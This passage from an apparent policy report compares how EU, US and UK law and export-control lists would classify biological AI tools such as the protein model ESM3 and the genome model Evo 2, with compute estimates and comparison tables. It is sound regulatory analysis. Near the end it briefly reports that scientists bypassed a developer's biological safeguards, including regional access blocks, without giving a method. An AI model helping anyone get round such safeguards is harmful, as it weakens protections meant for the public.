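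Paragraph 19 explains the language requirement. Models trained to generate language can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and in the Commission's view no other kind of output gives a model such a wide range of abilities. A model that meets the test can still fall outside the class if it writes only song lyrics, but paragraph 20 includes a model that fails the test if it "exceptionally" shows significant generality and handles many distinct tasks.

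The guidelines are not binding, but the European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that the Commission will base its enforcement on them. A provider that ignored them would have to count on the Court of Justice interpreting the Act differently.

Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) applied these rules to ESM3 in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*. They found that ESM3 easily meets the requirement that other software can build on the model, because researchers already feed its candidate proteins into screening and laboratory work. They found it harder to establish that ESM3 is general. Under Recital 98, models count as general if they have at least a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and learned from a large amount of data by self-supervision (predicting parts of the data without human labels). This favours including ESM3, whose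 smallest version has 1.4 billion parameters. But the typical examples in Recital 99 are models that generate text, audio, images or video, which suggests that legislators were thinking of something much broader than proteins.

Hopkins argues that ESM3 does generate language, because it reads and writes sequences of amino acids much as a chatbot reads and writes words, and paragraph 17 never specifies *human* language. Scientists often make this comparison, and Ruiz Serra and colleagues describe protein models as learning an "alphabet" and biology as having a "grammar". But it is a strained reading of the guidelines. Paragraph 19 treats language as important because a model can use it to communicate and reason about almost anything, and ESM3 can't discuss the weather or explain its own designs. Qureshi and colleagues, who would like the Act to cover ESM3, still conclude that paragraph 17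 seems to exclude it.

Hopkins's alternative is paragraph 20. ESM3 can generate a protein sequence, predict a structure, find a sequence to fit a given structure and predict a function, and it needs little retraining to switch between these tasks. Epoch AI also groups ESM3 and Evo 2 with leading chatbots in a "general-purpose" category, which makes up about 13% of its database, although that label has no legal force. However, the Commission lists models built specifically for chess, weather or "physical systems" as too narrow. A sceptical official could call all of ESM3's tasks variations on one task, relating a protein's sequence to its shape and function.

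Hopkins also points out that biological models combine unusually well, since one model's output can serve as another's input. This matters for tool E, the general-purpose agent, but adds little to the case for generality, because Article 3(63) already treats ease of integration into other systems as a separate requirement, which a narrow component can meet. Paragraph 20 therefore leaves ESM3's status arguable, and its provider could reasonably conclude that the model is outside the class.

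### How much compute ESM3 used

Qureshi and colleagues give the smallest version of ESM3 a training compute of 1.07 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about ten times the threshold in paragraph 17. That figure almost certainly belongs to the largest version. A standard estimate for models of this type is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

where a token is one small unit of training data. The six consists of roughly two operations per parameter to make a prediction and four to work out how to correct it. The formula reproduces one of the guidelines' own examples, reported in PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*: a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens comes to 7.5 × 10²² FLOP.

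Qureshi and colleagues report 771 billion training tokens for ESM3. One pass through that data gives the following estimates.

| Version of ESM3 | Parameters | How people get it | Estimated compute | Above 10²³ FLOP? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 1.4 billion | Free download | 6.5 × 10²¹ | No |
| Medium | 7 billion | Through the company's interface | 3.2 × 10²² | No |
| Large | 98 billion | Through the company's interface | 4.5 × 10²³ | Yes |

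These figures are rough because developers often make more than one pass through their data. The large version would reach 1.07 × 10²⁴ FLOP after about 2.4 passes, which is plausible. The small version would need about 165 passes, which is implausible, and about 15 even to reach 10²³ FLOP. Hopkins also attributes the 10²⁴ figure to the large version.

The correction changes the legal analysis because the small version, which anyone can download, appears to fail both parts of the test in paragraph 17. If the Commission dropped the language requirement and kept the compute threshold, the test would cover the large version, which the company offers only through an interface with safety filtering, but not the small one, which lacks those controls.

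Recital 98 supports the opposite classification for the small model because it sets a threshold for parameters but not for compute. The Commission chose 10²³ FLOP as typical of a billion-parameter model trained on a large dataset. By the same formula, such a model would be trained on about 17 trillion tokens, more than 20 times as many as ESM3. The Commission thus calibrated the threshold on models with far more training data than protein databases supply. This doesn't settle whether compute is a sensible criterion for biological tools.

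### Systemic risk

The Act's definition of systemic risk comes closest to describing a capability externality, because it covers harm to people other than a model's users. Article 3(65) includes reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security or "the society as a whole". Recital 110 mentions chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks and the lowering of barriers to weapons development. Annex XIII, which lists criteria for identifying general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, gives biological sequences as an example of model inputs and outputs.

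Article 51 provides two ways into this class. A model qualifies if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The Act presumes that a model has them if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The Commission can also designate a model with equivalent capabilities or impact, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. Even the large version of ESM3 used about a tenth of the compute needed for the presumption, so designation is the only realistic way in.

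Both routes apply only to general-purpose models, which excludes most biological tools before anyone considers their danger. If a provider can show that a model is too narrow, the question of whether it could help make weapons never arises. Checking breadth first seems wrong, because a specialised model could pose a greater biological risk than a chatbot precisely by being better at biology.

Article 55 imposes the kind of duties that biosecurity experts want. A provider must evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it do harm), assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft. These duties apply even if the model is released openly. Most providers are likely to show compliance through the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document whose safety chapter requires signatories to assess chemical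 and biological risks. Hopkins notes that the Code covers both models that could lead to more attacks (growth in *N*, in the earlier notation) and models that could make an attack more devastating (growth in *S*).

The case for applying these duties to ESM3 is less certain than the legal debate may suggest. Qureshi and colleagues divided the path to a biological attack into seven steps and judged that access to ESM3 could make four of them easier. They based these judgements, which they describe as subjective, on the model's documentation and did no experiments to check them. They also cite researchers who think that today's biological tools are unlikely to increase the real-world risk. The analysis gives the Commission good reason to test ESM3, but it doesn't measure how much the model would help an attacker.

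Ruiz Serra and colleagues find that the Act presupposes methods for evaluating biological models that nobody has yet developed. It is also unclear which models' capabilities ESM3 should have to match, since it may outperform leading chatbots at designing proteins but can't do most of what they do. Annex XIII offers some help because it refers to state-of-the-art thresholds for each type of input and output, which would allow the Commission to compare ESM3 with other models of biological sequences.

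### Proposed remedies

Qureshi and colleagues propose three changes within the Act. The quickest is for the Commission to read "generality" broadly, treat ESM3 as a general-purpose model and designate it under Article 51. This needs no new legislation and would impose the full duties of Article 55. But the Commission would have to justify its decision with current evidence, which is thin, and defend a reading that its own guidelines discourage. Hopkins objects that deciding model by model could produce uneven results and leave models unregulated if nobody refers them to the Commission.

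The Commission could instead revise the guidelines, either by dropping the language requirement or by accepting models that are versatile within one field. This would give every developer the same notice, and the Commission could do it alone. But revision would achieve little on its own. Providers of ordinary general-purpose models have duties on documentation and copyright, and free and open-source models can be exempt from most of the documentation, according to the Commission's FAQ. The provider of an openly licensed protein model might then need only a copyright policy and a summary of its training data. Neither would help prevent someone from using the model to make a weapon, so revision is useful mainly as a step towards designation. Qureshi and colleagues therefore prefer to combine revision with designation.

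The most thorough option is to amend Article 51 so that the Commission could designate a dangerous model whether or not it is general-purpose. Parliament and the Council would probably have to change Article 3(65) too, because it defines systemic risk as a risk specific to general-purpose models. Amending the Act would take years, but this is the only one of the three options that corrects the underlying mistake.

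The AI Act now has a precedent for a trigger based on capability. The Omnibus banned AI systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, whether or not those people have ever used the system. Under the new Article 5(1a), a provider can break the ban even if the system isn't intended to make such images. The ban applies if the system's design, training or capabilities make them a foreseeable and reproducible result without significant technical modification, and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards.

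A similar clause for biological tools would be harder to apply. An inspector can recognise a forbidden image by looking at it, but Ruiz Serra and colleagues warn that even trained biohazard experts may struggle to identify a dangerous biological design without specialised tools. The precedent shows that EU legislators are willing to regulate by capability, but the clause works because someone can easily check the result.

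The EU does not appear to have adopted any of the three remedies. The European Commission's page for its guidelines lists a publication date of 18 July 2025 and no later revision. The Omnibus, which Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* dates to 27 July 2026, left the definitions of general-purpose models and systemic risk unchanged. The Joint Research Centre (2025) laid some groundwork in October 2025 by releasing six external studies on general-purpose models, including methods for assessing their compute and capabilities.

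Qureshi and colleagues report that the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, had already concluded by January 2025 that the Act does not fit specialised foundation models well. They also suggest addressing the problem outside the Act, through the EU's dual-use export list and the proposed European Biotech Act.

Any remedy would be less effective for models already in circulation. Providers of general-purpose models that reached the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, and ESM3 dates from 2024. By the 2027 deadline, people will have had three years to download the small version, and the provider can't recall those copies even if it has a new duty.

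### Results for the five tools

| Tool | Research exemption | High-risk system | General-purpose model | Systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: scan reader | No | Yes, as a medical device | No | No |
| B: drug-design model | Probably not | No | No | No |
| C: ESM3 | Probably not | No | Probably not under current guidelines | No, unless reclassified and designated |
| D: genome model | Unsettled for open nonprofit release | No | Probably not under current guidelines | No, unless reclassified and designated |
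| E: general-purpose agent | No | Only for listed uses, such as hiring | Yes, through the model it runs on | Yes, if that model is above 10²⁵ FLOP or designated |

The results for A and E are sensible. The Act protects patients from a faulty scan reader (A) and requires the provider of a leading general-purpose model (E) to examine whether the model could help someone make a weapon. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the duties on general-purpose models with fines.

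Tool D's class can change with its use, as it does under the medical-software grid. Diagnostic software built on a genome model could be high-risk as a medical device, while the same model offered for download would remain unclassified.

Tool B is harder to cover than C or D because revising the guidelines wouldn't be enough. A model that proposes small molecules and predicts their toxicity is narrow on almost any definition, and it may need far less compute than the thresholds specify. Only an amendment that allowed a model to be classified as a systemic risk without being general-purpose could cover it. Until then, its provider's main obligation is the general duty to support AI literacy among staff.

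The Act covers Tool E more fully than the other tools because the provider of its model must assess risks that stem from the model's *use*, which should include using it to run a protein-design program. But the provider of that program has no matching duty to test it or warn anyone about what it can do. If someone builds the agent on a general-purpose model that is below 10²⁵ FLOP and not designated, no provider in the chain has to assess the combination for biological risk.

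## Classifying the same tools under United States and United Kingdom rules

Neither the United States nor the United Kingdom has a general AI law like the EU's. The American rules that might cover tools B to E are scattered across state laws on the largest models, conditions on federal research money, and companies' promises to the White House. The United Kingdom relies mainly on regulators set up before modern AI, and on a government institute that tests models but can't license or ban them. Both countries regulate tool A, the scan reader, as a medical device, but how they would treat the other four is an open question.

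### The executive order that named biological models

For less than fifteen months, the United States had a federal rule that singled out biological models. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of 30 October 2023, told the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies developing "dual-use foundation models". The order defined these partly by their capabilities, such as making it substantially easier for non-experts to produce biological or chemical weapons. A model met the definition even if its provider had added safeguards to prevent users from accessing those capabilities.

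Until the department settled the technical details, companies had to report any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. For models trained primarily on biological sequences, the threshold was 10²³ operations, a thousand times lower.

These interim thresholds applied to any model, general-purpose or not. Models specialised in biological sequences were covered at a lower threshold, whereas under the EU AI Act that specialisation can exclude a model.

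The large version of ESM3 was above the biological threshold, and the small, downloadable version was well below it. The Arc Institute reports that the largest version of Evo 2 has 40 billion parameters and was trained on about 9.3 trillion tokens. By the formula used earlier for ESM3, that is roughly 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations, which is also above the threshold. Tool B would probably not have been covered, because a drug-design model learns mostly from small molecules and their measured effects, which are not biological sequences.

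Companies only had to tell the government about their training plans, how they protected the model's weights from theft, and the results of adversarial tests. They didn't need permission to train or release anything. The order addressed "companies", so it was unclear whether a nonprofit such as the Arc Institute would have had to report. Nobody had to settle this, because President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 and the institute released Evo 2 the following month.

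The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026), updated in November, finds no federal law that gives an agency broad authority over AI, in biology or in general.

### State laws on frontier models

Some states have acted instead. *California SB 53*, which became law on 29 September 2025, applies to "frontier models", which are foundation models trained using more than 10²⁶ "integer or floating-point operations". It defines a foundation model as one that is "trained on a broad data set", "designed for generality of output" and "adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks".

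Biological tools fail the compute condition by a wide margin.

| Model | Estimated training compute | Revoked US order: 10²³ for biological data | EU presumption of systemic risk: 10²⁵ | California: 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESM3, small | 6.5 × 10²¹ | Below | Below | Below |
| ESM3, large | 4.5 × 10²³ to 1.07 × 10²⁴ | Above | Below | Below |
| Evo 2, largest | 2.2 × 10²⁴ | Above | Below | Below |

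Evo 2 would need about 45 times as much compute to reach California's threshold, and the large version of ESM3 at least 93 times as much. Both would also have to meet the statute's generality conditions. A biologist might well call Evo 2's training data, which includes genomes from across the tree of life, a broad data set, but it is hard to describe a model that writes only DNA as designed for generality of output. The statute doesn't specify whether variety within one science is enough.

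California's law could cover a specialised model in one case, when it is built from a frontier model, because the law counts the compute for the original training run together with any later fine-tuning or other material modification. If the developer of a leading chatbot trained it further on biological data, the 10²⁶ operations used to train the original would count towards the new version's total. The new version would probably still be a foundation model, as long as it kept its general abilities. The position is less clear if a different company did the extra training, because the statute defines a frontier developer as someone who has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model.

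The statute's definition of harm suits dual-use tools much better than its definition of a model. "Catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. One qualifying incident is a model giving "expert-level assistance" to someone who makes or releases a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The definition covers third parties because the victims need no connection with the model.

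The definition doesn't cover every way in which they could be harmed, however. If a well-meaning laboratory used an AI design and accidentally let something dangerous escape, nobody would have created or released a weapon. The accidents that concern GovAI therefore fall outside the definition, unless the model was acting without meaningful human oversight and did something that would be a crime, such as assault, if a person had done it.

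California also excludes information that the public could get in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model. This is a rough version of the uplift test, since it compares the model with what people could find without it. Other foundation models don't count as sources, so a company can't excuse its chatbot by pointing to a rival's. But a protein model too narrow to be a foundation model would seem to count. If anyone can download one that produces similar designs, the developer of a general-purpose agent could argue that the agent's designs don't add to its risk. The absence of rules for tool C could then weaken the rules for tool E.

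Another exclusion covers harm that a frontier model causes together with other software, if the model "did not materially contribute to the harm". An agent that chooses a design program, runs it and explains the results to someone who couldn't have done so alone has surely contributed. That is harder to say of an agent that only speeds up the work of an expert who already knew how to use the program.

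The heaviest duties fall on "large" frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue including affiliates. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and comply with it. They must also publish summaries of their risk assessments by the time they release a new frontier model. Smaller frontier developers need to publish only basic facts about the model, but they too must report critical safety incidents. The state requires companies to describe their own thresholds for acceptable risk and holds them to what they wrote, but doesn't set the thresholds itself. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds signs of a wider consensus on using published safety frameworks.

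New York has adopted the same definitions. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 and a negotiated rewrite on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The rewrite, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. It also bars large frontier developers from developing or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement includes details such as the company's owners and contacts, so the requirement is closer to a business registration than a safety licence. An office within the state's Department of Financial Services will administer the law.

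New York exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state to the extent that they do academic research on AI models. A university there could train a very large biological model for research without any duty under the act. For now, the exemption makes no difference to tools C and D, which are outside the act anyway. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) notes that Illinois has also enacted a frontier law.

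California's legislators knew that a high compute threshold would miss some models. In the law's findings, they accept that models from smaller companies or "behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk" in future, and that the state may then need more legislation. But the finding is about foundation models, so it applies more to cheaper chatbots than to specialised design tools.

The law also requires California's Department of Technology to recommend each year, from 2027, whether to update the definitions. The department must consider whether developers can tell in advance if they are covered, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the result. A compute threshold does well on all three criteria, while a test of a model's biological capabilities would do poorly on at least the first.

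### Federal research money

The US government has more control over publicly funded laboratories than over software. In May 2025, President Trump's Executive Order 14292 suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which makes a biological agent more dangerous, and called for new oversight rules. The United States Government (2026) then issued its *Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, dated 20 July.

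Cobb (2026) explains in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* that earlier oversight relied on a limited list of regulated pathogens, whereas the new policy focuses on the potential consequences of the research. This approach should suit AI-designed biology, because no list can include an organism that nobody has made yet.

The policy bars federal funding for research with a biological agent if the work could have significant negative consequences for society and seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of seven listed outcomes. If the work only has the potential to do so, an independent body must review it before an agency can fund it. The scientist proposing the research makes the first judgement and must confirm it in writing. The independent body may audit up to a quarter of the negative judgements each year. Scientists or institutions that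 fail to recognise and report dangerous research can lose their funding and be barred from receiving more for up to five years.

The policy doesn't prohibit purely computational research, even when scientists build software for designing new biological agents or use it to design them. The restrictions begin when a research proposal includes plans to create or modify an agent that came from the computational work and meets the policy's definitions. A university could therefore use a federal grant to train tool D and release it to the public, but would need a review, or might be refused the money, if its own scientists wanted to make certain designs in the laboratory.

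An exception applies to work involving an "entity of concern", such as an institution in a country that the government regards as a security threat. Federal money can't support such work, even if it is computational. The exception depends on who the partners are and where they work, so if two groups built identical genome models, only the one with a partner on the government's list would lose its funding.

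Drawing the line at physical work has a reasonable argument behind it. A design on a computer can't infect anyone, and the Congressional Research Service points out that AI-generated designs may not be viable. Reviewing every computational project could also make the few worrying ones harder to spot. The line suits accidents well, because an accidental release requires something physical, and the laboratory that makes it is often the one that applied for the grant.

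The line works badly for misuse, because the person who makes the dangerous object may be a stranger who downloaded the model and will not apply for a federal grant. The policy can reduce accidents in funded laboratories, but it does not change *u*, the term in the earlier formula for the uplift that the published model gives to everyone else.

The policy also mostly excludes privately funded research. Institutions that receive federal life sciences funding must look for risky projects that they fund in other ways and report them every year. The government only "strongly" encourages institutions without federal funding to set up similar oversight, though not doing so may affect their chances of getting federal money later. According to a footnote in the policy, stopping all such research would take further legislation. The Federal Select Agent Program is the only overarching federal scheme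 of biosafety and biosecurity law with enforceable penalties, according to the Congressional Research Service, and it covers only certain agents and toxins. A drug company that develops tool B with its own money would not have to submit anything.

Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) reported in August that the policy was due to take effect in mid-November. Federal agencies have 180 days from its issue, until mid-January 2027, to write their own guidance, and the 2025 suspension continues until that guidance and the new review system are in place. Infectious disease experts told the publication that limits on carefully regulated research could leave the country less prepared for outbreaks. Any rule restricting biological tools would face the same objection, probably with more force, because far more laboratories use such tools than conduct gain-of-function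 experiments.

For AI, the policy promises an interagency group to "monitor advancements" where AI and biology meet. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) presents this as the administration's alternative to refusing to fund biological research that uses AI. The policy gives the group no power to require tests or delay a release. A separate November 2026 policy on DNA orders puts its duties on suppliers and their customers, not necessarily on the developers of design tools.

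### The White House accord and the bills in Congress

The federal government has a more direct but voluntary arrangement with the largest AI companies. On 29 September 2026, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI, according to *What's In A Name?* by the law firm Arnold & Porter. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to do so, according to Reuters (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

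Coverage here depends on whether a company has signed. It could in principle include biological tools, because Google's AI laboratory makes several, including the protein-structure model AlphaFold. The minimum standards will determine whether auditors examine them. The developers of ESM3 and Evo 2 are not among the six companies, so the auditors have no reason to examine tools C and D.

Three proposals in Congress would go further. According to Hashim and colleagues, they share a design in which a new regulator in the Commerce Department would set up evaluations of advanced AI and the government could block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

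The July text of the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in the U.S. House, uses California's definition of a frontier model, including its generality conditions and 10²⁶ threshold. It also protects third parties in much the same way, but its weapons clause adds cyber weapons and refers to assistance "that is not publicly available" instead of "expert-level" assistance.

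That text required the regulator to set the compute threshold so that the law covered models that present catastrophic risk and excluded those that don't, but it allowed the regulator only to raise the threshold. If an evaluation had shown that a model trained with 10²⁴ operations was dangerous, the regulator could not have lowered the threshold to cover it. The EU's AI Act is more flexible here, since the Commission can designate a general-purpose model below the threshold.

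The spending and revenue thresholds would exclude small developers too. A "large" frontier developer, which has to publish a safety framework, is one that has spent at least $1 billion on AI development in the past three years and had more than $50 million in revenue. Few organisations that make only biological tools are likely to come close.

Other parts of the July text would be useful in a rule for tools C and D. The text treats the release of a model's weights as a possible "substantial modification" that calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. A new assessment at that point makes sense, because in the earlier worked example, putting tool B online multiplied the danger to strangers by five although the model stayed the same.

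The text also treats risk mitigation as acceptable if it makes a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This test includes harm to people outside the company, which a developer's own accounts would leave out. But mitigation can pass the test even if the people who bear the risk receive none of the benefits.

Representative Lori Trahan has since revised the FRONTIER Act, and Obernolte is not formally a sponsor of the new version. Hashim and colleagues call it the least prescriptive of the three proposals, with no binding federal safety standards.

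Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a licensing system for "advanced AI models", which would need approval before release. This has been described as formalising what the Trump administration already does. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before even internal use. Both proposals target frontier AI. Whether they covered a protein model would depend on whether the final definition of a covered model included a biological threshold like the one in the 2023 order, or a capability test that didn't require the model to be general-purpose.

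The SAFE draft would also hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, whom AI proposals rarely mention explicitly. But this provision fits an agent that breaks into a stranger's computer better than a design tool that gives a poisoner exactly what they requested.

None of the proposals is likely to become law soon. Bills that the present Congress doesn't pass will lapse when it ends in early January 2027, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Most of the SAFE draft's measures would then take another 18 months to start.

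### Sector regulators in the United Kingdom

In its 2023 white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, the British government proposed that existing regulators apply five general principles, including safety, fairness and accountability, to AI in their own fields. The principles have no statutory force, so a regulator can act only with powers that Parliament gave it for some other purpose. The government declined to assign risk levels to whole technologies or sectors.

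Regulators usually hold those powers to protect a particular group of people. The medicines and medical devices regulator protects patients, the Information Commissioner data subjects, and the Financial Conduct Authority the customers of banks and investment firms. Each regulator knows where a system will be used. This is the main argument for the British approach, because the same program may need close attention in a hospital and very little in a warehouse.

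No regulator is clearly responsible for a tool whose danger arises outside the settings that regulators oversee. If a company offers tool C to protein researchers, it is not selling a medical device, handling personal data or advising on investments, so each regulator could correctly conclude that the tool is outside its remit.

Workplace law contains the closest thing to a general duty towards strangers. Section 3 of the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 requires employers, so far as is reasonably practicable, to run their business without exposing people outside their workforce to health and safety risks. A factory operator owes this duty to its neighbours even if they have never bought anything from it. The duty might also cover a company that publishes a dangerous model, since publishing is part of its business. But the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which enforces the act,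 would have to treat a criminal's later decision to misuse the model as a risk arising from the developer's work. That would be a considerable step for an inspectorate that usually deals with machinery, construction sites and hazardous substances.

### The AI Security Institute

One British body, the AI Security Institute, does study capability directly. The government set it up in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in February 2025. It tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, including the ability to help someone make chemical or biological weapons, and checks how well their safeguards hold up.

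The institute is a research body inside a government department. It has no power to license a model, delay a release or order a developer to add safeguards, and it depends on developers for early access. It can still influence a company that has agreed to be tested, because the company will find it awkward to ignore a bad result. It has no such influence over a developer that never agreed, or a university group that simply uploads its weights.

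In July 2024 the government announced that it would seek legislation on the developers of the most powerful AI models, but it had not introduced a bill by the end of 2025. Such a law could give the institute's findings legal consequences, but its effect on tools B to D would depend largely on how it defined "most powerful". If Parliament measured power by size and generality, as California did, the law would again leave out biological tools.

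The United Kingdom and the United States have both already endorsed a broader definition. At the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, they were among 28 countries that, with the EU, agreed a declaration on AI safety. It described frontier AI mainly as highly capable general-purpose models, but also included specific narrow AI with capabilities that could cause harm. ESM3 or a toxicity predictor could meet that description even if it can do nothing outside its own scientific field. However, the declaration is a political statement that does not require anyone to test or restrict a model, and neither country has made the passage about narrow AI a trigger for legal obligations.

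### British rules on genetically modified organisms

British law becomes much stricter once a design enters a laboratory. The Genetically Modified Organisms (Contained Use) Regulations 2014 apply in Great Britain to work with genetically modified organisms in closed facilities. Before starting, the organisation responsible must assess the risks to human health and the environment and put the work into one of four classes, from class 1 (no or negligible risk) to class 4 (high risk). The class determines how strictly the laboratory must contain the organisms. The organisation must also notify the Health and Safety Executive of most work above class 1, and get its consent before starting work in the two highest classes.

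The regulations protect people outside the laboratory as well as those in it. They apply to private companies as much as to universities with public grants, an important difference from the American research policy. Scientists at a British start-up who used tool D to design an altered bacterium would have to assess it before growing it, whoever funded the work.

But the regulations apply to organisms, so they don't cover designing the bacterium on a computer, publishing the design or releasing the model that produced it. They also don't cover most of what tool B makes possible, because a small molecule isn't an organism. A purified protein isn't one either, although a laboratory that uses modified bacteria to produce the protein would need to assess the bacteria.

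Requiring an assessment before laboratory work begins catches honest mistakes, including those of GovAI's "gray zone" actors if they know about the rule and follow it. Someone planning an attack would not notify HSE. Against such a person, the regulations help mainly by making unnotified work an offence, which gives the authorities grounds to act if they discover the laboratory in time.

### The three systems compared

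| Rule | Trigger | Who is protected | Binding force |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: high-risk systems | Intended purpose | Mainly patients and people whom a system assesses | Binding law; duties begin in stages |
| EU AI Act: systemic risk | Generality, then compute or designation | The public | Binding law, with fines |
| California and New York frontier laws | Generality and 10²⁶ operations | The public, from very large harms | Binding, but developers set their own risk thresholds |
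| US research policy | Federal funding and work with a biological agent | The public | Condition of funding |
| White House accord | A company's signature | Not tied to one group | Voluntary |
| UK sector regulators | Use within the regulator's field | Usually patients, consumers or data subjects | Binding under older laws; AI principles are not |
| UK AI Security Institute | Agreement with the developer | The public | None |
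| UK rules on modified organisms | Physical work with an organism | Workers, the public and the environment | Binding, with consent for the riskiest work |

Several of these rules protect the public at large, so AI law does not entirely ignore third parties. But the rules exclude the biological tools because they apply only when a model is large and general or a scientist is handling something physical. Tools C and D meet neither condition, and tool B is even further from meeting them.

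| Tool | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| A: scan reader | Regulated as a medical device | Regulated as a medical device |
| B: drug-design model | No rule for the tool; FDA draft guidance if its predictions support a drug application | No rule for the tool |
| C: ESM3 | No current rule for the tool; the revoked order's threshold covered the large version | No rule for the tool; laboratory rules if someone makes a modified organism |
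| D: genome model | No current rule for the tool, except on funding with an entity of concern; laboratory policy applies to some funded work | Device or privacy law for use on patients; laboratory rules if someone makes a modified organism |
| E: general-purpose agent | State frontier laws if its model exceeds 10²⁶ operations | Sector rules for particular uses; testing by agreement |

The funding exception for entities of concern could also apply to computational work on tools B and C, but it is most relevant to D because academic and nonprofit groups often build genome models.

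Tool E again receives the most attention, though less than in the EU. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations belongs in its systemic-risk class. The same model is below the threshold in California and New York, and its developer has no duty there to assess whether it could help someone make a weapon. In Britain, the institute might test the model if the developer agreed.

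Even above the American threshold, safeguards depend heavily on companies knowing who their users are. The Congressional Research Service describes a September 2026 report in which Anthropic found that working scientists had bypassed its biological safeguards, including regional access blocks. Anthropic did not assert that they meant harm. A frontier developer can discover such cases because its model runs on computers it controls. The developer of ESM3 has no comparable record of what people do with the small version once they have downloaded it.

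## What export control lists catch and miss

Long before AI laws existed, governments used export controls to classify goods by what they can do. During the Cold War, Western countries kept common lists of strategic goods that companies could not freely sell to the Soviet bloc. In 1985, after Iraq had used chemical weapons made with imported materials, several governments founded the Australia Group to coordinate controls on exports that could help a weapons programme. The Australia Group's *Control List of Dual-Use Biological Equipment and Related Technology and Software* (2025) includes any fermenter that holds at least 20 litres and can grow microorganisms without releasing aerosols. The listing applies even if the buyer produces vaccines, and whether or not the people a misused fermenter might harm have any connection to the buyer or seller.

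Medical, privacy and consumer rules lack this feature. If classifying by capability were enough, export control should already cover tools B to E.

### How a list entry works

An entry on an export control list names an item and usually sets a technical parameter. Other rules specify which destinations require a licence and which end uses require one regardless of destination. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs American dual-use controls, added a typical entry for flow cytometers, which measure several characteristics of individual cells. *Controls on Certain Laboratory Equipment and Related Technology* (2025) lists a cytometer if it has 26 or more detectors or channels, or if its maker specially designed it for spectral analysis. Exporters need no licence to ship one to a group of mostly allied countries. BIS will normally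 refuse a licence for China, and for most other destinations it considers how much the instrument would add to military potential.

Exceptions in export control lists sometimes depend on a product's intended purpose. The Australia Group lists certain sealed laboratory isolators regardless of their "intended use", but excludes filtration equipment that the manufacturer specifies for filtering patients' blood. The cytometer entry excludes instruments that the FDA has authorised as medical devices.

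The lists come from two main international groups. The Australia Group, with 42 countries and the EU, covers chemical and biological items, while the Wassenaar Arrangement covers conventional arms and dual-use goods such as advanced electronics. Neither group's list binds an exporter until a government adopts it. The EU does so in Annex I of Regulation 2021/821 and the United States in its Commerce Control List. The UK government's *UK Export Control List 2025* (2025) builds on an older EU regulation and marks each entry with a letter for the group it came from. Because the three lists share their sources, a biological model has much the same status under each.

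### Looking for a biological model on the lists

A downloaded model consists of weights and the code that runs them. The Australia Group defines software as programs, meaning sequences of instructions that a computer can execute. The code meets that definition, but the weights are only numbers. The weights may be closer to "technology", which means specific information necessary to develop, produce or use a product. Technology can take the form of "models", but *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, traces that word in the American rules back to at least 1996, well before AI models existed.

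Software is controlled only where an entry mentions it, and the Australia Group's biological equipment list has one such entry. It covers software designed for listed DNA synthesisers that is "capable of designing and building functional genetic elements from digital sequence data". Tool D, the genome model, can propose DNA, but it was not designed to run a synthesiser and can't build anything. Tool C, which designs proteins, fits the entry even less.

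BIS explained in the Federal Register (2021) why it adopted this entry. One commenter objected that a "capable of" test could cover technology whose main purpose had nothing to do with making a controlled item, and that the exporter might not know it could make one. BIS replied that covering only software designed to generate pathogens and toxins would have been far too narrow. This is a good argument for classifying by capability, but BIS applied it to only half the entry. The other half still requires the software to be "designed for" a listed machine, which excludes tool D.

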